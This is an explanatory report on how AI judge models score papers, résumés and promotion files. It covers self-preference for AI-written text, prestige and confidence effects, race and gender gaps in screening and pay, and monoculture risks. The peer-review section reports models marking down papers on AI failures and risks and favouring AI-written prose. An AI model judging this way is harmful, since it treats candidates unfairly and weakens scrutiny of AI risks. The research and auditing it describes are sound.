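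|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 5.44 | 5.77 | 47% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5.69 | 5.86 | 49% | 71% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.65 | 5.79 | 47% | 71% |

The score gaps are small, but they changed many decisions, probably because so many papers were close to the cut-off. DeepSeek's reviewer had a smaller gap than GPT-5.5, although DeepSeek models had written the papers. That fits the résumé experiments, where judges mostly favoured AI-written text in general rather than their own.

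The AI-written papers had one unfair advantage because they reported predicted results instead of results from actual experiments. Li and colleagues capped the predicted improvements at the size reported in the matching human paper, but invented results can still be tidier than real ones.

On the 15 pairs where the models favoured the AI-written paper by the largest margin, people preferred the human-written paper in 57% of judgements and the AI-written one in 33%. The models were most likely to be wrong on these pairs, so the figures are weak evidence about the other 85.

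Polishing experiments better separate the effects of wording and results. When a model reworded 40% of a human paper and kept the findings, the average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, had models rewrite 60 ICLR papers with no new experiments, and scores rose by 0.45 points on average. But the rewriting model had also read an AI review of the original, so it could answer objections as well as improve the prose. Some of its changes also added interpretations that the results didn't support.

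In real peer review, AI-assisted reviews' apparent favouritism towards AI-assisted papers seems to come largely from leniency towards weak papers. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) analysed 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from three conferences, using vocabulary to estimate which papers and reviews were AI-assisted. At ICLR, AI-assisted reviews scored human-written papers 0.25 points higher than other reviews did, and AI-assisted papers 0.63 points higher. This 0.38-point gap shrank to 0.10, which could be chance, in comparisons of reviews of the same paper. AI-assisted reviews were lenient towards weak papers in general, and AI-assisted papers were more often weak.

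Leniency can't fully explain the results of Li and colleagues, though. A lenient reviewer narrows the gap between a weak paper and a good one but doesn't rank the weak one higher. Sharma and colleagues also mostly studied people who had used AI for help and could overrule it.

AI authorship doesn't guarantee a high score either. In *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) had four models rate 120 AI-written economics papers and 1,100 published ones. GPT-4o mini rated the AI-written papers highly, but the other three mostly rated them level with or slightly below papers from the lowest-ranked quarter of the ranked journals. The comparison is shaky, even after an adjustment for length, because the AI-written papers averaged 1,400 words and the published ones around 12,000.

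### Names, institutions and track records

Some journals and conferences reveal authors' names to reviewers. In an early test, Ye, Pang and colleagues (*Are We There Yet?*, 2024) replaced the names of authors or their employers with famous ones, and the share of papers rated positively rose from 36.8% to about 41%.

Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025), in *Justice in Judgment*, had nine models review 252 ICLR papers, changing one detail about the author at a time. All nine favoured authors from highly ranked universities. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, one of the most biased, gave accepted papers a higher score when the author was listed at a highly ranked university in 25% of comparisons, a lower score in 7%, and the same score in the rest. The effects of gender were smaller and differed between models.

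Whole-number scores hid part of the preference. Ministral 8B gave accepted papers the same score in 94% of comparisons. But when the researchers averaged the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the model gave it, the highly ranked university scored higher in 69% of comparisons and lower in 27%.

Two of the tests resemble promotion decisions. In both, the models scored the same paper under different descriptions of its author. One test compared a senior researcher with an undergraduate, and the other compared an author who had 100 publications in top venues with one who had none. Nearly all the models scored the paper higher for the senior researcher more often than for the undergraduate. Every model favoured the author with 100 publications, who won at least 20% of comparisons and rarely lost.

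In *Prestige over merit*, Howell, Wang and colleagues (2025) found much smaller effects with GPT-4o mini, in 402,500 responses about ten papers. Naming a less prestigious university lowered quality scores by 1% or less and raised the rate of rejection recommendations from 6.7% to 7.2%. Because a leading journal had already published all ten papers, few were near the borderline, where a small penalty matters most.

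Human reviewers can be swayed far more than language models by an author's name. Pataranutaporn and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which 23% of reviewers recommended rejecting a finance paper when it carried a Nobel laureate's name, and 65% when it carried the name of his little-known co-author.

### Confidence, bad news and length

Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Style over Substance?*, had Claude Opus 5 rewrite each of 504 ICLR papers in a confident and a cautious version. Six models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, reviewed each version separately. Confident wording had a strong and consistent advantage. A similar comparison of wording typical of native and non-native writers, both free of grammatical mistakes, showed much smaller effects that varied by model.

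The original papers had 1.5 hedges per 1,000 words, the confident versions 0.8 and the cautious ones 13.6. Because the cautious versions changed far more, the gap in scores may be mainly a penalty for heavy hedging. The rewriting may also have changed the content slightly, since "the results suggest" is a weaker claim than "the results show". Light hedging probably does little harm. The rewrites that Baumann and colleagues tested scored higher than the originals, though they contained more words such as "may" and "suggests" as well as more emphatic ones such as "robust".

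Models also seem to mark down papers about the failures or risks of AI. Li and colleagues matched such papers with papers that proposed new methods and had the same human score. The three models scored the papers about failures or risks 0.31 to 0.48 points lower.

The evidence on length is weaker. Ye and colleagues found that longer papers more often got positive ratings, but they didn't lengthen any papers to test this, so the longer ones may have been better. In the simulation by Li and colleagues, the AI-written papers were shorter and still scored higher.

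More pages may not help if the model makes little use of them. When Ye and colleagues gave one reviewing system only the title, abstract and introduction, its average rating was 5.76, compared with 5.82 for whole papers. The system used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and newer models may make more use of the full text. An employer could repeat the test by removing the later years from a promotion file.

### Compressed scores

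Judge models give papers a narrow range of scores, as they do school essays, but the scores for papers cluster above the human average. When Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4o write complete reviews, nearly every paper got a 6 or 7, regardless of how human reviewers rated it. In tests by Baumann and colleagues, GPT reviewers gave an average score of 7.3 and Claude reviewers 6.1, while human reviewers gave 4.3.

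Llama 3.3 70B was even more generous. Pataranutaporn and colleagues asked it to assess papers for a top economics journal on a six-point scale, where 5 means that a paper needs only minor clarifications. Its average score was 5.72, although many of the papers came from low-ranked journals. All four models in that study gave higher average scores to papers from better journals, so scores bunched near the top of a scale can still carry some information about quality.

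Studies differ on how closely AI scores match human scores. Baumann and colleagues report a correlation of only 0.15, while Li and colleagues report 0.40 to 0.59. But Li and colleagues included only papers that humans had scored 4 and below or 6 and above. Leaving out the papers in between makes agreement look better, and most of the hard decisions are about those papers.

### What is known about appraisal and promotion

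A brief search found no experiment in which a model rated employees, ranked colleagues or decided promotions. *BiasLab* (2026) measures models' leanings on six workplace topics, but a model's leaning for or against managers in general is poor evidence of how it would assess a particular manager.

In the hiring study *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a model was more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same résumé and rated her as more qualified, but recommended lower pay for her. An employer that uses appraisals to set pay should therefore check the pay recommendations as well as the ratings.

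Models may also fill gaps in a file with assumptions. Howell and colleagues had GPT-4.1 nano invent academic CVs for a set of names and universities. It gave tenure, a permanent academic post, to 31% of the women and 55% of the men, compared with real US figures of 41% and 54%. A file that states each person's position leaves the model less to guess.

### Four files for one promotion

The following example is invented, and its conclusions are inferences from the tests on papers, résumés and interviews. Four colleagues whose work has been equally good are up for one promotion.

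| Employee | Manager's report | Who worded the report | Self-assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amara | 300 words | Manager alone | Plain |
| Ben | 1,200 words | Manager alone | Cautious |
| Chen | 600 words | Manager with an AI tool | Plain |
| Dana | 600 words | Manager alone | Confident |

If the employer puts all four files in one prompt in alphabetical order, Amara comes first. Some models in the hiring tests favoured the first of several strong candidates, and people up for promotion tend to be strong, so coming first may help her. With other models it would hurt her. Scoring each file separately avoids the problem, but if all four get a 7 and the software lists ties alphabetically, Amara will be first again.

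Ben's report is four times as long as Amara's. It's hard to predict whether a model would give too much credit for length, but even an unbiased judge might favour Ben, because a longer report can contain more evidence. Perhaps Ben's manager has five people to write about and Amara's has twenty. A common word limit would make the reports similar in length, but Amara's manager would still know less about her work than Ben's manager knows about his.

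Chen benefits from a manager who uses AI. Suppose Amara's work was slightly better, and a judge would have given her 7.4 and Chen 7.3 if both managers had written without AI. If AI wording adds 0.25 points, as polishing did for papers, Chen gets 7.55. Rounded to whole numbers, Amara gets a 7 and Chen an 8. If the scores without AI had been 7.1 and 7.0, both would have got a 7, and rounding would have hidden the effect.

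The same manager probably writes the reports for Chen's whole team, so everyone on it benefits. Job applicants can decide whether to use AI, but Amara can't make her manager use it. The employer could test for this effect by checking whether a team's scores jump when its manager starts using an AI tool.

A model would probably prefer Dana's self-assessment to Ben's, judging by the tests of confident wording. Self-promotion can also misstate the facts. Dana might write "I delivered the new payment system" when three people built it. A promotion file contains colleagues' comments that could contradict her, but none of the peer-review tests show whether a model would notice the contradiction. An employer can find out by planting a false claim in a test file.

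Earlier ratings could count twice in a promotion decision. They are fair evidence, unlike an author's fame in peer review, but if a high rating last year also makes the model score this year's work more generously, it affects the result again through the new score. Having the model score this year's work before it receives the earlier ratings would prevent that.

An employee whose job is to find faults could also get lower ratings if the lower scores for papers about failures carry over to appraisals. A safety inspector's best work, for example, may read like a list of things that went wrong.

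### Deciding and summarising

An employer could also have the model summarise the files for a panel of people who then decide. ICLR has a similar step, in which a senior researcher reads all the reviews of a paper and writes a "metareview" with a recommendation. Sharma and colleagues gave GPT-4o the reviews of 230 papers and asked it to decide whether to accept each one. It accepted 44, all of which were among the 107 that the conference had accepted. GPT-4o had been too generous as a reviewer, so an employer can't assume that a model's leniency in one task will carry over to another.

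GPT-4o alone was much harsher than people, but senior researchers who used AI to write their metareviews didn't simply copy such harsh verdicts. For papers with similar review scores, the odds of acceptance were about 24% higher with an AI-assisted metareview than with a human one. This difference isn't necessarily an effect of the tool, since people who chose to use AI may have been more lenient anyway.

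*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes how the AAAI conference added one labelled AI review, without a score or recommendation, to each of 22,977 papers, alongside the usual human reviews. Among the reviewers and senior committee members who answered a survey, 14% said the AI review had changed their evaluation and 56% said it hadn't, though people don't always notice what has influenced them. About half of the respondents agreed that the AI review had missed points a human would probably have caught.

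Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, ran a randomised trial at ICML, another machine-learning conference. Some reviewers had to work without AI, while others could use it to understand papers and polish their reviews, but not to judge the papers. Acceptance rates (26.5% and 27.0%) and scores were almost the same under the two policies. Many reviewers broke the rules, but AI use was still much higher under the permissive policy, where 92% of survey respondents said they had used it, compared with 23% under the ban.

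That suggests limited help has little effect on average, but the trial didn't test reviewers who read a summary instead of the paper. NeurIPS and EMNLP, two other AI conferences, also set up trials in 2026. According to Baumann and colleagues, NeurIPS randomly assigned reviewers to no AI help, open-ended help or structured help, while EMNLP showed AI reviews only to authors and didn't use the reviews in its decisions.

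Summaries of the four colleagues' reports, equal in length and written in the same style, would hide Ben's hedging, the polish of Chen's report and the difference in length between Ben's report and Amara's. But the model would still choose what to keep. It might drop the one line in Amara's short report about a project she rescued, and the panel wouldn't know unless someone read the file. It might also turn Dana's boast into a neutral statement that she delivered the payment system, which the panel could mistake for an established fact rather than her claim. Requiring the summary to name the source of each claim would make that mistake less likely.

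An employer can test whether wording still influences the panel by running a matched-pair experiment. The employer has the model summarise two differently worded versions of each file, then shows the two summaries to different panel members.

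## Which kinds of human favouritism a model removes, keeps or reverses

Human favouritism is an advantage that an evaluator gives someone for personal ties, similarity or group membership rather than merit. A judge model has no personal ties to the applicants, so it can remove the advantage of knowing the evaluator, provided the file doesn't reveal the connection. It keeps some other advantages, such as that of having attended a prestigious university. It sometimes favours the same sex or racial group as human employers do, and sometimes reverses their preference.

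### The argument for replacing human evaluators

The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Human evaluators favour their friends, people like themselves and members of certain groups.
2. A model has no friends and no background of its own, and an employer can hide an applicant's name and group from it.
3. A model therefore can't play favourites, so its errors are fairer than human ones.

Good evidence supports the claim about people, but the claim about models is weaker. A model can pass on an advantage without a motive if the file contains traces of that advantage and the training data links those traces with praise. An employer can also hide names from human recruiters, so the part of the argument about names supports hiding them as much as it supports using a model.

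### Friends on the committee

The best-known measurement of favouritism based on personal ties comes from Sweden. Wennerås and Wold (1997), in *Nepotism and sexism in peer-review*, analysed 114 applications for postdoctoral fellowships in medical research. The scores were confidential, and The Independent reported that the researchers had to go to court to get them.

Reviewers rated each applicant's scientific competence from 0 to 4. Among equally productive applicants, those with a tie to a committee member scored 0.22 points higher, and men scored 0.21 points higher than women. A woman had to be 2.5 times as productive as the average man to get the same score.

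The funding council barred members from scoring applicants they had ties with, but those applicants still had an advantage. Wennerås and Wold suspected that the other members were generous to their colleagues' protégés. A model that scores each application in a separate request has no colleagues to please, so the case for replacing human reviewers is strongest here. However, the figures come from one funding body in the 1990s, and ties may matter more or less elsewhere.

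Whether a model removes the advantage of a personal tie depends on what the application contains. It may name a former supervisor, include a letter from a family friend or note that a current employee referred the applicant. The tie then enters the model's input as a warm reference. A human reader might know that this referee praises everyone, but the model usually lacks that information.

References can also introduce group bias into an applicant's file. Bocconi University's *When Your Career Is Decided by Adjectives* (2025) describes research by Alessandra Casarico and colleagues on hidden biases in the wording of references, such as the difference between calling someone "exceptional" and calling them "tireless". Deleting the applicant's name from such a letter doesn't remove these adjectives.

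An employer could measure how much a personal connection affects its model's scores by adding a line such as "referred by a current employee" to copies of the same applications. If scores rise, the employer still has to decide whether a referral is favouritism, useful evidence or both.

### People like the evaluator

Similarity is harder to measure than a personal tie. For *Hiring as Cultural Matching*, Rivera (2012) interviewed 120 people who recruited for elite American law firms, investment banks and consultancies, and observed one firm's recruiting from the inside. The evaluators looked for people who shared their leisure pursuits, experiences and manner, and often gave this more weight than concerns about who would be most productive. Interviews can show how recruiters think about their choices, but not how much a shared hobby affects job offers, so there is no figure here comparable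 to the 0.22 points in Sweden.

A model has no hobbies, so it cannot favour an applicant for sharing one. In the experiment by Vohra and Ravikiran, described earlier, models declared a tie when applications differed only in details such as a hobby. This is some evidence that using a model removes this kind of favouritism, at least when the model can declare a tie.

But people who share a culture also tend to share schools and ways of talking, and those do affect models' judgments. All nine models in the peer-review test by Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues favoured authors from highly ranked universities. The interview experiments suggest that models also favour confident speech. An applicant with the background that Rivera's recruiters liked could therefore still do well with a model, though not because of a school shared with the evaluator.

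Models also prefer AI-written prose, which resembles the human preference for similar people. But human recruiters differ in their tastes, so an applicant who doesn't appeal to one interviewer may appeal to the next. A second interview with the same model is much less likely to go differently.

### Black and White names

Researchers have run large experiments on how both people and models respond to names. For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large US Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 Fortune 500 companies. Employers contacted applicants with distinctively Black names 2.1 percentage points less often than those with distinctively White names.

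Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, copied this design with 14 models in place of the employers. They built pairs of applicants with the same education, work history, age and gender, and gave one a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. They used 6,007 real entry-level job postings. The models assessed each applicant separately, answering "yes" or "no" to whether the employer should arrange a phone screen.

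Only pairs with different answers say anything about bias, so the gap is:

```
gap = (pairs with a yes only for the White name
       − pairs with a yes only for the Black name) / all pairs

GPT-3.5 Turbo: (953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.12 percentage points
```

GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only 2023 model in the test, favoured White names about as much as the human employers had. Gao and colleagues conclude that it favoured them more, but they compare its gap with an adjusted human figure of 1.6 points rather than the 2.1 points that Kline and colleagues give as their main result.

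None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names. Nine significantly favoured Black names, although two of those nine results could be due to chance, given the number of tests. The gender results followed a similar pattern. The table shows five of the models. A positive number means the model favoured White or male names, and a negative number means it favoured Black or female names.

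| Model | Race gap, in points | Gender gap, in points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.12 | 1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.37 | −0.03 (not significant) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 (not significant) | 0.11 (not significant) |

Llama 3.1 8B had the largest race gap, 3.01 points in favour of Black names, and Claude 3 Haiku had the largest gender gap, 5.80 points in favour of women.

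Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models. They may be right, but their older generation is a single model. They also suggest that models first overcorrected and are now moving towards neutrality as training methods improve. OpenAI's models fit that explanation, going from 2.12 to −0.61 to −0.14. GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Zhipu, fits less well, since it still favoured Black names by 1.60 points.

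A small gap between groups can also hide many arbitrary decisions. Changing the name altered Llama 3.1 8B's answer in 3,643 pairs, or 15% of them, and most of those changes cancelled out. An applicant who lost a phone screen because of a name is no better off because someone of the same race gained one. Comparing two White names would show how much these changes have to do with race.

### Experiments that disagree about race

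Other experiments support the idea that chatbots no longer share the employers' bias. In *Auditing large language models*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues altered application materials to suggest different races and genders, then asked models to rate the candidates. The models slightly favoured women and candidates who weren't White. The researchers suspect this results from post-training, the later stage in which developers adjust a model's behaviour and try to correct such biases.

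VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025) summarises a test of five leading models in which women scored higher than men with similar qualifications, but Black men scored lower. An audit that compared all Black applicants with all White ones would average Black women's higher scores with Black men's lower ones, and might find little difference between the two groups.

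Brookings' *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* reports a third experiment, a simulation in which the software favoured White-associated names in 85% of tests and Black-associated names in 9%. Names associated with Black men did worst. The software ranked résumés by how similar their text was to the job description, so it wasn't a judge model in the usual sense.

This difference in method probably matters. A chatbot's post-training discourages it from treating people differently by race, and a question about hiring may well trigger that training. A program that only measures similarity between texts never answers a question, so it may reproduce associations in the text it learned from. None of these experiments compares the two methods on the same résumés, so this explanation is a guess. Still, if an employer's software uses a similarity search to cut 1,000 applicants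 to 50 and a chatbot to rank those 50, a reassuring test of the chatbot doesn't show that the search is fair.

### The Bocconi study on gender

*Automating Inequality?* follows gender bias from résumé writing through screening to salary. Researchers at Bocconi University published it in PNAS in November 2026.

Antipov (2026) reports in *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ* that researchers had six models write 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations in the United States, 60 for each combination of model and occupation. The models were GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Llama 3.3 70B and one each from DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI. The researchers varied the applicant's gender in the instructions and kept everything else the same. They then asked models to rate the applicants and suggest a salary.

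The gender gap in scores was close to zero when averaged over all occupations. But women scored about 2.7% lower than men in occupations where they hold less than about a tenth of the jobs, and higher by about the same amount where they hold more than 80%.

Even a gap of 2.7% can affect who gets through, because many applicants score close to a cut-off. In a simulated first round of screening, women in the most male-dominated occupations were 4.8 percentage points less likely to pass.

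Human employers show a similar pattern, which the models seem to have kept. Kline and colleagues found no significant gender gap on average across their 108 companies, but some companies favoured men and others favoured women, and industry explained about half of the variation between them. The pattern also appears in *Gender Bias in Automated CV Evaluation*, which used over 14,000 synthetic CVs modelled on the Mexican labour market. Women in traditionally masculine roles scored higher when the CV presented them as men.

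An earlier version of the Bocconi work, presented in the seminar abstract *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination* (Elass, Gauthier and colleagues, 2024), reported that models discriminate against women, especially in male-dominated occupations. By 2026 the average gap had disappeared, but the gaps by occupation remained. Newer models may explain the change, which would fit the results of Gao and colleagues, but the abstract doesn't give enough detail to tell.

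### Why hiding the name isn't enough

The Bocconi study also tests whether an employer can hide an applicant's gender. The résumés that models wrote for women put more emphasis on friendliness, helping colleagues and taking on extra duties, which rarely earn anyone a promotion. The researchers removed names, pronouns and other direct references to gender and trained a program to guess which gender each résumé was for. Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026) gives the program's accuracy as 81%, compared with about 50% for random guessing if the genders were equally common.

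To separate the effect of wording from the judge's own bias, the researchers changed the stated gender on a finished résumé and had a model score it again. The scores changed, so the judge reacted to the label. They also depended on whether the first model had worded the résumé for a man or a woman. Deleting the label removes the judge's direct reaction but not the difference in wording.

That 81% applies to résumés written by models that knew the applicant's gender. Résumés that people write themselves may reveal more or less about their gender. When the writing model got detailed information about education and experience, the differences in wording shrank, presumably because it had less to make up, but the bias in scoring persisted.

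A model can invent other disadvantages when it has little information. Stanford University (2025) describes a study in Nature in which ChatGPT wrote résumés that made women look younger and less experienced than men. It also rated older men higher, even when it started from the same information. A woman who lets a chatbot fill in gaps in her résumé should check that it hasn't understated her experience.

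### Pay

The models have kept the human bias in favour of men more consistently in pay than in selection. When the Bocconi researchers stated the applicant's gender, the models suggested 1.6% less for women on average, or about $79 on a monthly salary of $5,000. In occupations with especially large gender pay gaps, the difference reached about $186.

*AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (2026) reports a bias in the same direction in salary advice. When gender was stated explicitly, recommended salaries were $2,408 higher for men on average, and they were higher for men in all six combinations of occupation and age. In a second experiment, where only names signalled gender, all four models recommended higher salaries to applicants with men's names.

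These models advised applicants on how much to ask for rather than screening them, but the advice can still affect the outcome. A woman who takes the model's figure as a neutral valuation may ask for too little. If the employer's model also suggests a lower figure for her, the employer may offer her less as well.

Models prefer women in some selection experiments, but they don't necessarily favour women in other decisions. For example, the model in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* preferred to hire women but recommended lower pay for them, and an audit of selection alone would have missed the pay gap.

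### Why the direction keeps changing

Part of the disagreement between experiments comes from the jobs they include. Suppose a model marks women down by 2.7% in male-dominated jobs and up by 2.7% in female-dominated ones. An audit's result then depends on the mixture:

```
80% male-dominated jobs:  0.8 × (−2.7) + 0.2 × 2.7 = −1.6%
50% of each:              0.5 × (−2.7) + 0.5 × 2.7 =  0.0%
20% male-dominated jobs:  0.2 × (−2.7) + 0.8 × 2.7 = +1.6%
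```

Three auditors could test the same model and report a bias against women, no bias and a bias in their favour, depending on which occupations they tested. In SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), Carlos Carrasco Farré, a professor of AI at Toulouse Business School, says he thinks these opposite biases explain why earlier studies contradicted each other. He warns that a system can look fair on average without being fair in any particular occupation.

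That can't be the whole explanation, because in Rozado's comparisons, described earlier, women led even in male-dominated professions. The format matters as well, since women hardly led at all when each candidate was scored alone. The mix of jobs could also account for some of the pro-female gap that Gao and colleagues found, since their entry-level postings included assistants and coordinators, but they don't break down the results by occupation.

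In side-by-side comparisons, an auditor who doesn't control for the order of the candidates can get a false result. When Yin and colleagues paired men with women, GPT-4o-mini chose the woman 54.8% of the time, but it chose the candidate in its preferred position 92.8% of the time. An auditor who always put the men in that position would report a large bias towards men.

The way a prompt conveys gender can also matter. When the Bocconi researchers used a man's or woman's name instead of stating the gender, five of the six models still suggested lower pay for women in occupations with large pay gaps, but GPT-5.4 suggested higher pay for women. This may be because that model associates different things with a name than with an explicit label, or because the particular names also conveyed other information, such as age or class.

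A prompt can also push the model towards using a name. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026) includes a condition that asks for a salary "based on the name only". The researchers note that this wording may encourage the model to rely on the name, and they treat the result as a stress test rather than an example of typical use. A full résumé gives a model better information to use.

Instructions about fairness have unpredictable effects. In the Bocconi study, asking the models to be gender-neutral changed very little. Telling them to favour women raised women's scores far too much regardless of occupation, by over 20% according to Carrasco Farré. An employer who adds a sentence on diversity to the prompt could turn a small bias against women into a large one against men.

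One experiment can find a bias towards men and another a bias towards women without either being wrong, because they may have used different jobs, formats or models. A result is useful to an employer mainly if the test resembled the employer's own system.

### New stereotypes

An experiment by researchers at Princeton and the University of Chicago suggests that models can develop prejudices they didn't learn from people, contrary to what the argument for replacement assumes. As Sky TG24's *Quando l'AI discrimina nei colloqui di lavoro* (2026) describes it, models took part in a simulated hiring process with candidates from invented ethnic groups, so they can't have learned stereotypes about these groups in training. They still ended up sorting candidates into types of job by group, and did so more than people did.

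If the first two successful engineers happen to come from one group, the model may keep choosing engineers from that group, as people also do. It then gets no evidence of how the others would have done, and each new success seems to confirm the choice.

Most of the judge models in the earlier experiments couldn't form new stereotypes from hiring results, because they assessed each application in a fresh session and never learned how anyone performed. An employer that gives its model a record of past hires and their results, hoping to improve its choices, could also lead the model to form new stereotypes.

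### Field trials with real applicants

Experiments on invented résumés can't show whether a model chooses better employees. A few trials with real applicants come closer to showing this, but they mostly don't measure favouritism.

The largest study is Jabarian and Henkel's *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), which Chicago Booth Review covered in *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*. Working with a recruitment company, they randomly assigned 70,000 applicants for customer-service jobs to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. Compared with human interviews, AI interviews led to 12% more job offers, 18% more people starting work and 17% more people still in the job after 30 days.

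The AI interviews produced more recruits, and these were about as likely as the others to stay for the first month. By that measure they seem to have been about as good, but thirty days is a short time, and people stay in jobs for many reasons besides being good at them.

More importantly, the AI only asked the questions. Human recruiters assessed every interview and decided whom to hire, so any favouritism in those decisions could have survived. The trial is good evidence that a machine can conduct an interview, but it provides little evidence about whether a judge model would have been fairer than the recruiters.

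In *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) study the assessment itself, using a field experiment in which applicants submitted answers on an online platform without meeting an interviewer. They report that the human recruiters' assessments showed several cognitive biases that the AI's did not. That supports the case for replacing recruiters with AI, but a cognitive bias isn't always favouritism. A recruiter who marks someone down because the previous applicant was brilliant makes a mistake without favouring any friend or group.

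The Ghanaian trial by Awuah and colleagues comes closest to a direct test because GPT-4's grades decided whether some applicants advanced, while human grades decided it for others. GPT-4's top choices received offers far more often than the human graders' top choices, so it was clearly better at predicting who would impress the interviewers. But the interviewers were also human, and if they had favourites of their own, a model could score well partly by predicting that favouritism.

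A future trial could measure favouritism directly by recording which applicants know someone at the organisation. If the model and the recruiters hire equally good people, but the recruiters hire more of their acquaintances, favouritism probably explains the difference.

### Are the remaining errors fairer?

Even if a model ignores personal ties, an applicant may still lose because a rival's letter sounded more like a chatbot's. That seems less corrupt than losing to the manager's nephew, because nobody has abused a position of trust, but the reason is just as irrelevant to the job.

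Errors are also easier to accept when they are spread among different people, but a model's biases disadvantage the same people each time, such as those who hedge or who write without AI. These people may lose again with every employer that uses the same model. Human bias varies between employers, which gives applicants some chance of avoiding it. In the experiment by Kline and colleagues, the fifth of companies that discriminated most by race accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost, so many of the other companies treated them much better.

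The argument for replacing human assessors with a model therefore works for personal ties that the file doesn't mention. A model still favours people from prestigious universities and, in the Bocconi study, people of the gender that already dominates an occupation. Many recent chatbots reverse the human racial bias or show none, while the similarity search that Brookings describes kept it.

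## When many employers rely on the same evaluator

A biased model can do more harm than an equally biased recruiter, because an applicant faces the same bias at every employer that uses the model. The amount of added harm depends on how often those employers misjudge the same applicants.

### One applicant and five employers

Suppose five employers each have a 30% chance of wrongly rejecting a qualified applicant. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five reject the same applicant is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. If all five use one model that always gives the same verdict, the chance is 30%.

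The average number of wrong rejections is 1.5 out of five in both cases, but the shared model concentrates them on fewer people. It also raises the share of qualified applicants who pass all five screenings from 17% to 70%, so most of them would never notice a problem.

Real evaluators fall somewhere between these extremes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the chance that two evaluators make the same mistake. If both have the error rate p and their errors have the correlation ρ, it reduces to:

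```
P(both wrong) = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)
```

With five employers, the correlation alone doesn't determine the answer, so the table gives two simple versions. In the "all or nothing" version, the employers share a single verdict on some applicants and judge the others independently. In the "uneven risk" version, each applicant has their own probability of being wrongly rejected, drawn from a beta distribution, and each employer errs independently with that probability.

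| Correlation of errors | Rejected by both of two | Rejected by all five, all or nothing | Rejected by all five, uneven risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 0.24% | 0.24% |
| 0.1 | 11% | 3.2% | 1.2% |
| 0.25 | 14% | 7.7% | 3.8% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 15% | 11% |
| 0.75 | 25% | 23% | 20% |
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 makes rejection by all five about 5 to 13 times as likely as it would be with independent errors.

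*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) calls this pattern outcome homogenisation, where the same people get a bad result from every decision-maker. The paper measures it by dividing the observed share of people who fail everywhere by the share expected if decisions were independent. A ratio of 1 means no homogenisation, and the fully shared model above would give a ratio of about 123.

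The researchers expected the ratio to be higher for systems with shared components. Sharing training data generally did raise it in predictions about people's credit, income and employment. Sharing a large pretrained model had mixed effects. In one test with photographs, models trained from scratch failed the same people more often than models that shared a pretrained model. Failures clustered more by individual than by racial group, so an audit by race can miss people whom every system fails.

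### How a better ranking can lead to worse hiring

The theory behind this worry first focused on employers, not applicants. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) define algorithmic monoculture as many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. The term comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a whole crop of identical plants. Kleinberg and Raghavan show that monoculture can do harm even without such a disaster.

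In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. They choose in random order, and each takes the highest remaining candidate on its list. A firm can use its own recruiters' ranking or a more accurate one from a vendor, who gives every client the same list. If both use the vendor, the second firm often has to take the vendor's second choice. With separate rankings, it can often hire its own first choice.

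Suppose the vendor's first choice turns out well 80% of the time and its second choice 60% of the time. Two firms that share the list hire one each, so together they make 1.4 good hires on average. If they instead rely on their own recruiters, whose first choices turn out well 75% of the time, and the two firms want different people, they make 1.5.

Firms in this example would do better to keep their recruiters. But Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that adopting an algorithm can be each firm's best choice whatever its rival does, even though both firms would hire better people if neither adopted it. Under two conditions that common models of ranking errors meet, there is always such an algorithm that is more accurate than the recruiters.

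The proof doesn't show that such losses are large or common. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there.

Applicants may even gain on average when firms share an evaluator. Peng and Garg (2023), in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, find that firms collectively hire better people when they judge independently, because a strong applicant is likely to impress at least one of them. But with a shared ranking, the top applicants get many offers and can choose the job they like best. A shared ranking also reduces the advantage of people who can send out many applications.

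### How often different models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, suggest that choosing a different AI company from its competitors does less to help an employer avoid monoculture than one would expect. They compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies.

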